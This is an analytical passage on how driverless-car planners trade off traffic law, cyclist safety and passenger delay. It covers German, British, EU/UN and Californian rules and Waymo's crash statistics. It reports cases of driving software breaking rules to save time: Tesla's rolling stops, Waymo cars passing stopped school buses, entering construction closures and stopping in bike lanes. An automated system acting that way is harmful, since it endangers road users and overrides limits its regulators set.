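The wording of the law matters as much as the numbers. Florida allows a vehicle to cross the line only to the extent necessary, so one that leaves a cyclist 1.5 m instead of the legal minimum of 0.91 m goes another 0.59 m over the line and may have to justify the difference. The law can therefore still conflict with giving the cyclist more room, but only beyond that minimum. In North Carolina, a driver can avoid having to justify the extra distance by changing lanes completely.

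Germany has no comparable exception. Its traffic code forbids crossing a solid line, and since 2020 it has also required a gap of at least 1.5 m when passing a cyclist in towns and 2 m elsewhere. A car on the 7 m road can't pass a cyclist without breaking one of these rules, so it has to stay behind.

A planner programmed only with the rule "solid line, no overtaking" would therefore be too strict in Britain and Florida. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes such a planner, which removes overtaking from its list of manoeuvres whenever it detects a no-passing zone. Another system covered in the paper retrieves the local traffic law and uses a language model to interpret it. This system could find the exception, but someone would still have to check that the model interpreted it correctly.

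### A constraint with a human exception in Germany

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, has had sections on driverless vehicles since 2021. Such a vehicle must obey traffic rules without help. If it cannot continue without breaking one, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it does not endanger road safety.

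In some other situations, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

The act thus lets a human lift the constraint of traffic law, but not the constraint against endangering people. The priority it gives to human life applies only when some harm is unavoidable. The procedure starts behind a van parked in the lane for the afternoon, but not behind the slow cyclist, because the vehicle can lawfully continue at 5 km/h for as long as the line lasts.

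This division seems sensible, since obeying the rule is pointless behind a parked van but not behind a slow cyclist. The drawback is that a vehicle that stops to request permission becomes an obstacle itself. The industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), asked for a more practical interpretation of the duty to remove a stopped vehicle from the road immediately.

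### An acceptable risk of breaking the law in Britain

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "legally" if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This is a chance constraint like the earlier limit on collision risk, except that Parliament did not set the acceptable level of risk or specify whether it applies per trip, per mile or per year.

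The test is stricter once an infraction has occurred. A single infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend, change or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, although the act does not require any of these. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an infraction on each ride, would commit an average of 50 infractions a week, and any one of them could lead to the fleet losing its authorisation. In practice the transport secretary would have to decide which infractions matter, and manufacturers would learn more about the acceptable risk from those decisions than from the wording of the act.

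As of June 2026, this part of the act was not yet in force. The minister must first consult representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups and prepare a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Lightwood (2026), a transport minister, launched the consultation on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, and it closed on 9 September. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

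The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists ten principles without ranking them. Three of them are that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, and interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. For the most part, these aims have to be balanced. The principle closest to a limit is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that made car passengers much safer by exposing cyclists to more risk would fail it, even if total injuries fell.

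None of the ten principles mentions delay, and the department considered passenger wellbeing but left it to other parts of the system. Delay could still count indirectly. The safety standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, and a British agency has adapted its driving-test framework to automated vehicles. Examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation, so a vehicle that never overtook a slow cyclist might lose marks where overtaking is legal and safe.

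The draft also affects planners that learn from human driving, because data from human drivers should represent people who are sober, attentive and obedient to traffic rules. A manufacturer therefore couldn't defend an illegal close pass by showing that many British drivers make one.

The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because British fleets will be too small at first to show whether they meet one. Small fleets are a fair reason not to require, say, 50 percent fewer deaths before authorisation, but a weaker reason to leave out numbers that could be checked on a test track, such as the gap a vehicle leaves when it passes a dummy cyclist.

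### European and United Nations guidance

An independent expert group appointed by the European Commission took a more permissive view of rule-breaking in 2020. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, treats traffic rules as a means to road safety. When a rule fits badly, the report recommends considering whether legislators should change it, the vehicle should be allowed to break it, or a human should take over and decide. This puts safety above the letter of the law but leaves open how clear the safety benefit must be. The report gives little support to crossing a painted line only to save time.

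The group also recommends that vehicles behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. This goes further than counting their injuries accurately. A planner that minimises total harm can leave cyclists at much higher risk than passengers if lowering the cyclists' risk would require large sacrifices elsewhere, and the group wanted manufacturers to narrow that gap. Its recommendations are not binding, and they don't specify how much delay to accept for equal protection.

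The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which countries first applied in 2021, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in, so traffic law constrains each manoeuvre. A newer draft United Nations regulation covers automated driving in general. According to the Department for Transport, it requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", along with a documented safety case and monitoring in service. This safety requirement is a minimum for the vehicle as a whole, and a manufacturer could meet it with many different weights on law, time and room for cyclists. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

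### Enforcement against driverless cars in California

For years, police in California who saw a driverless car break a traffic rule had nobody to fine. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could only report the turn to the company. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

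The procedure works more like a constraint than a price. A manufacturer can't treat the notice as a fixed charge for each illegal turn, because its permit is at risk. The DMV can restrict that permit, and did so in November 2026.

A California DMV order bars Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, and TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. The DMV concluded that the repeated incursions were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

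The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways because of the risk its cars created for road workers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order doesn't apply.

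### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

Tesla provides the clearest public example of software that broke a traffic rule to save time. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving system, which requires human supervision, could roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions with stop signs on every approach. According to the recall documents Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, the software did this only if the driver had enabled the function, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

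Under these conditions, other people's safety, as far as the sensors could judge it, came before saving time, and saving time came before obeying the stop sign. Many human drivers have the same priorities, and Gerdes and Thornton cited rolling stops when they argued for treating the law as a cost. NHTSA said that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla disabled the function. A regulator therefore turned a soft constraint into a hard one, at least for a rule as explicit as a stop sign.

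The function was available only in some driving profiles, so owners chose how strictly the car would obey the law when they selected a profile. Tesla continued to offer driving profiles, and versions released in October 2025 had settings ranging from Sloth, the most cautious, to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. The investigation did not establish that the profiles caused this behavior.

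Tesla names its driving modes after general temperaments, so one control combines choices that mostly affect passengers, such as waiting longer to change lanes, with choices that affect other people, such as passing a cyclist faster.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars have no human driver to supervise a driving profile, so the company chooses one driving style for everybody. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because passive cars held up traffic in busy cities. Passengers and other drivers noticed quicker starts and bolder lane changes.

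Assertive driving can be legal and safe. A car that hesitates at every junction is hard to predict, and the drivers behind may take risks to get past. But the change shows that a company can adjust the balance between progress and caution on thousands of cars without a vote or public hearing. Outsiders learned of the change from the cars' behaviour and from interviews.

A more serious problem involved cars passing stopped school buses. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, however long the delay. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because their software could let them pass such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases that school year, some after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. Waymo reported no injuries.

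Some of the cars had slowed or stopped before passing the school bus. Their planners may have weighed the rule against delay and eventually chosen to go. The cars could equally have misread the lights or classified the bus as a broken-down vehicle. The remedy depends on the cause, since a higher penalty for passing school buses won't help if the car doesn't recognise that the rule applies.

### Stops in bike lanes

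Stopping for passengers creates a conflict closer to the one in the cyclist case. A robotaxi that pulls into a bike lane saves its passenger a walk and keeps the traffic lane clear, but it forces cyclists to swerve into traffic or risk hitting an opening door. The Washington Post reported that Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, for offences such as stopping in prohibited places. Waymo said a car may stop briefly in a commercial loading zone when the alternatives are a congested main road or a place far from the passenger's destination.

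That explanation describes a trade-off between the parking rule, other traffic and the passenger's walking time. Making this trade-off in a loading zone is fairly harmless, but in a bike lane it shifts the burden to cyclists. A San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo in 2025, alleging that a passenger had opened a door into her path and that the impact threw her against a second Waymo car standing in the bike lane.

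In Britain, the Highway Code forbids driving or parking in a cycle lane with a solid white line during its hours of operation. The underlying regulation allows a car to enter the lane in some circumstances, such as to pass a stationary vehicle or avoid an accident, but it doesn't list dropping off a passenger. To comply, a planner brought over from San Francisco would need a different constraint, not only a different weight.

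Parking tickets work more like prices than DMV notices do. For a company that gives thousands of rides a day, 589 tickets are a small expense, and a planner that minimised cost would keep incurring them. A city that wants its bike lanes clear therefore can't rely on ordinary fines and may need to make keeping them clear a condition of the permit.

### Injury crashes

Despite these incidents, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes for its cars than for comparable human drivers. The company's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

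The figures for pedestrians and cyclists cited by the Department for Transport come from an earlier study, of 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Serious injury | 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo's researchers calculated these reductions by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing the result with human drivers' crash rate in the same areas. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human rate comes from police records. The researchers adjusted the human rate for minor injuries that are never reported to the police and for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

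The adjustments are reasonable, but the comparison depends on how many unreported human crashes the researchers assume, because robotaxi companies report almost every contact and human drivers don't. The researchers also compare the cars with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, rather than with the careful and competent driver in British law. The department notes this difference and also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. Claims depend partly on who was to blame, so they measure something slightly different from crashes, but the study avoids the problem of unreported crashes and also suggests that the cars are safer.

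Both studies used Waymo data, and neither covers other companies or rural roads with double lines. Still, modest errors in the estimated human crash rate could not explain an effect this large. If the true human rate of injury crashes with cyclists were half the estimate, the reduction would fall from 82 to 64 percent.

The record is good evidence that these cars injure fewer cyclists, but not that they give cyclists enough room. Suppose every close pass carries a collision risk of one in a million. A fleet could make 100,000 close passes and expect only 0.1 collisions, so even a habit of frightening cyclists would not show up in the crash figures. A fleet can also crash less than human drivers because it sees better and reacts faster, even if its priorities are the same as theirs or worse.

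### What behaviour reveals about weights

An outsider could film a company's cars behind slow cyclists to learn how the company weighs a cyclist's space against a passenger's time. Suppose the cars always follow for about 40 seconds and then pass, crossing the lane marking by a metre. If the planner minimises a weighted sum and nothing else differs between the options, a metre of crossing seems to carry the same weight as about 40 seconds of delay.

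Other kinds of software would produce the same footage. The car might have a timer, as the Delft supervision framework in effect did. A remote employee might have approved the pass, since Waymo's cars can request guidance from staff. The planner might have learned from human drivers and have no separate weight for time.

Varying the situation can rule out some of these explanations. A planner that weighs future delay should pass sooner when the double line continues for 2 km than when it ends in 200 m, whereas a timer would wait 40 seconds either way. If the car behaves the same way beside a dashed line, it isn't responding to the legal rule. If it still hasn't crossed the double line after an hour, the line is a hard constraint or close to one.

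Testers can compare a Tesla's selectable driving profiles using the same car, sensors and software version. If the car drives up behind the same test cyclist in two profiles and leaves a gap of 1.5 m in one and 0.8 m in the other, the difference comes from the settings rather than perception. The test wouldn't give the weights themselves, because a profile may change a speed limit, a minimum gap or the shape of a cost curve. Comparing a fleet before and after an update is less reliable, since one release can change both perception and priorities.

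Online videos are a poor substitute for such tests. People post videos of the car that drives into a closed lane but not of the thousands that go round it, so the videos show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. They also show only the manoeuvre the car chose, and estimating a weight in the planning objective requires knowing which alternatives the car rejected.

In Germany, the owner of a driverless vehicle must record its position and speed, and the number and times of the manoeuvres that a supervisor approved. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these records and may share anonymous data with universities for research. Researchers could then count how often supervisors let vehicles break a rule, and where. But the required data do not include the scores of rejected trajectories, so researchers could not tell how close the planner came to choosing another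 one.

The British act would let the transport secretary investigate "whether, how or why" an authorised vehicle committed an infraction. To explain why, a manufacturer that uses explicit weights could hand over those weights, the cost formulas and the alternatives the planner compared. A manufacturer whose planner is a single neural network could not do this, so the regulator would have to vary the scene and observe how the vehicle's behaviour changes.
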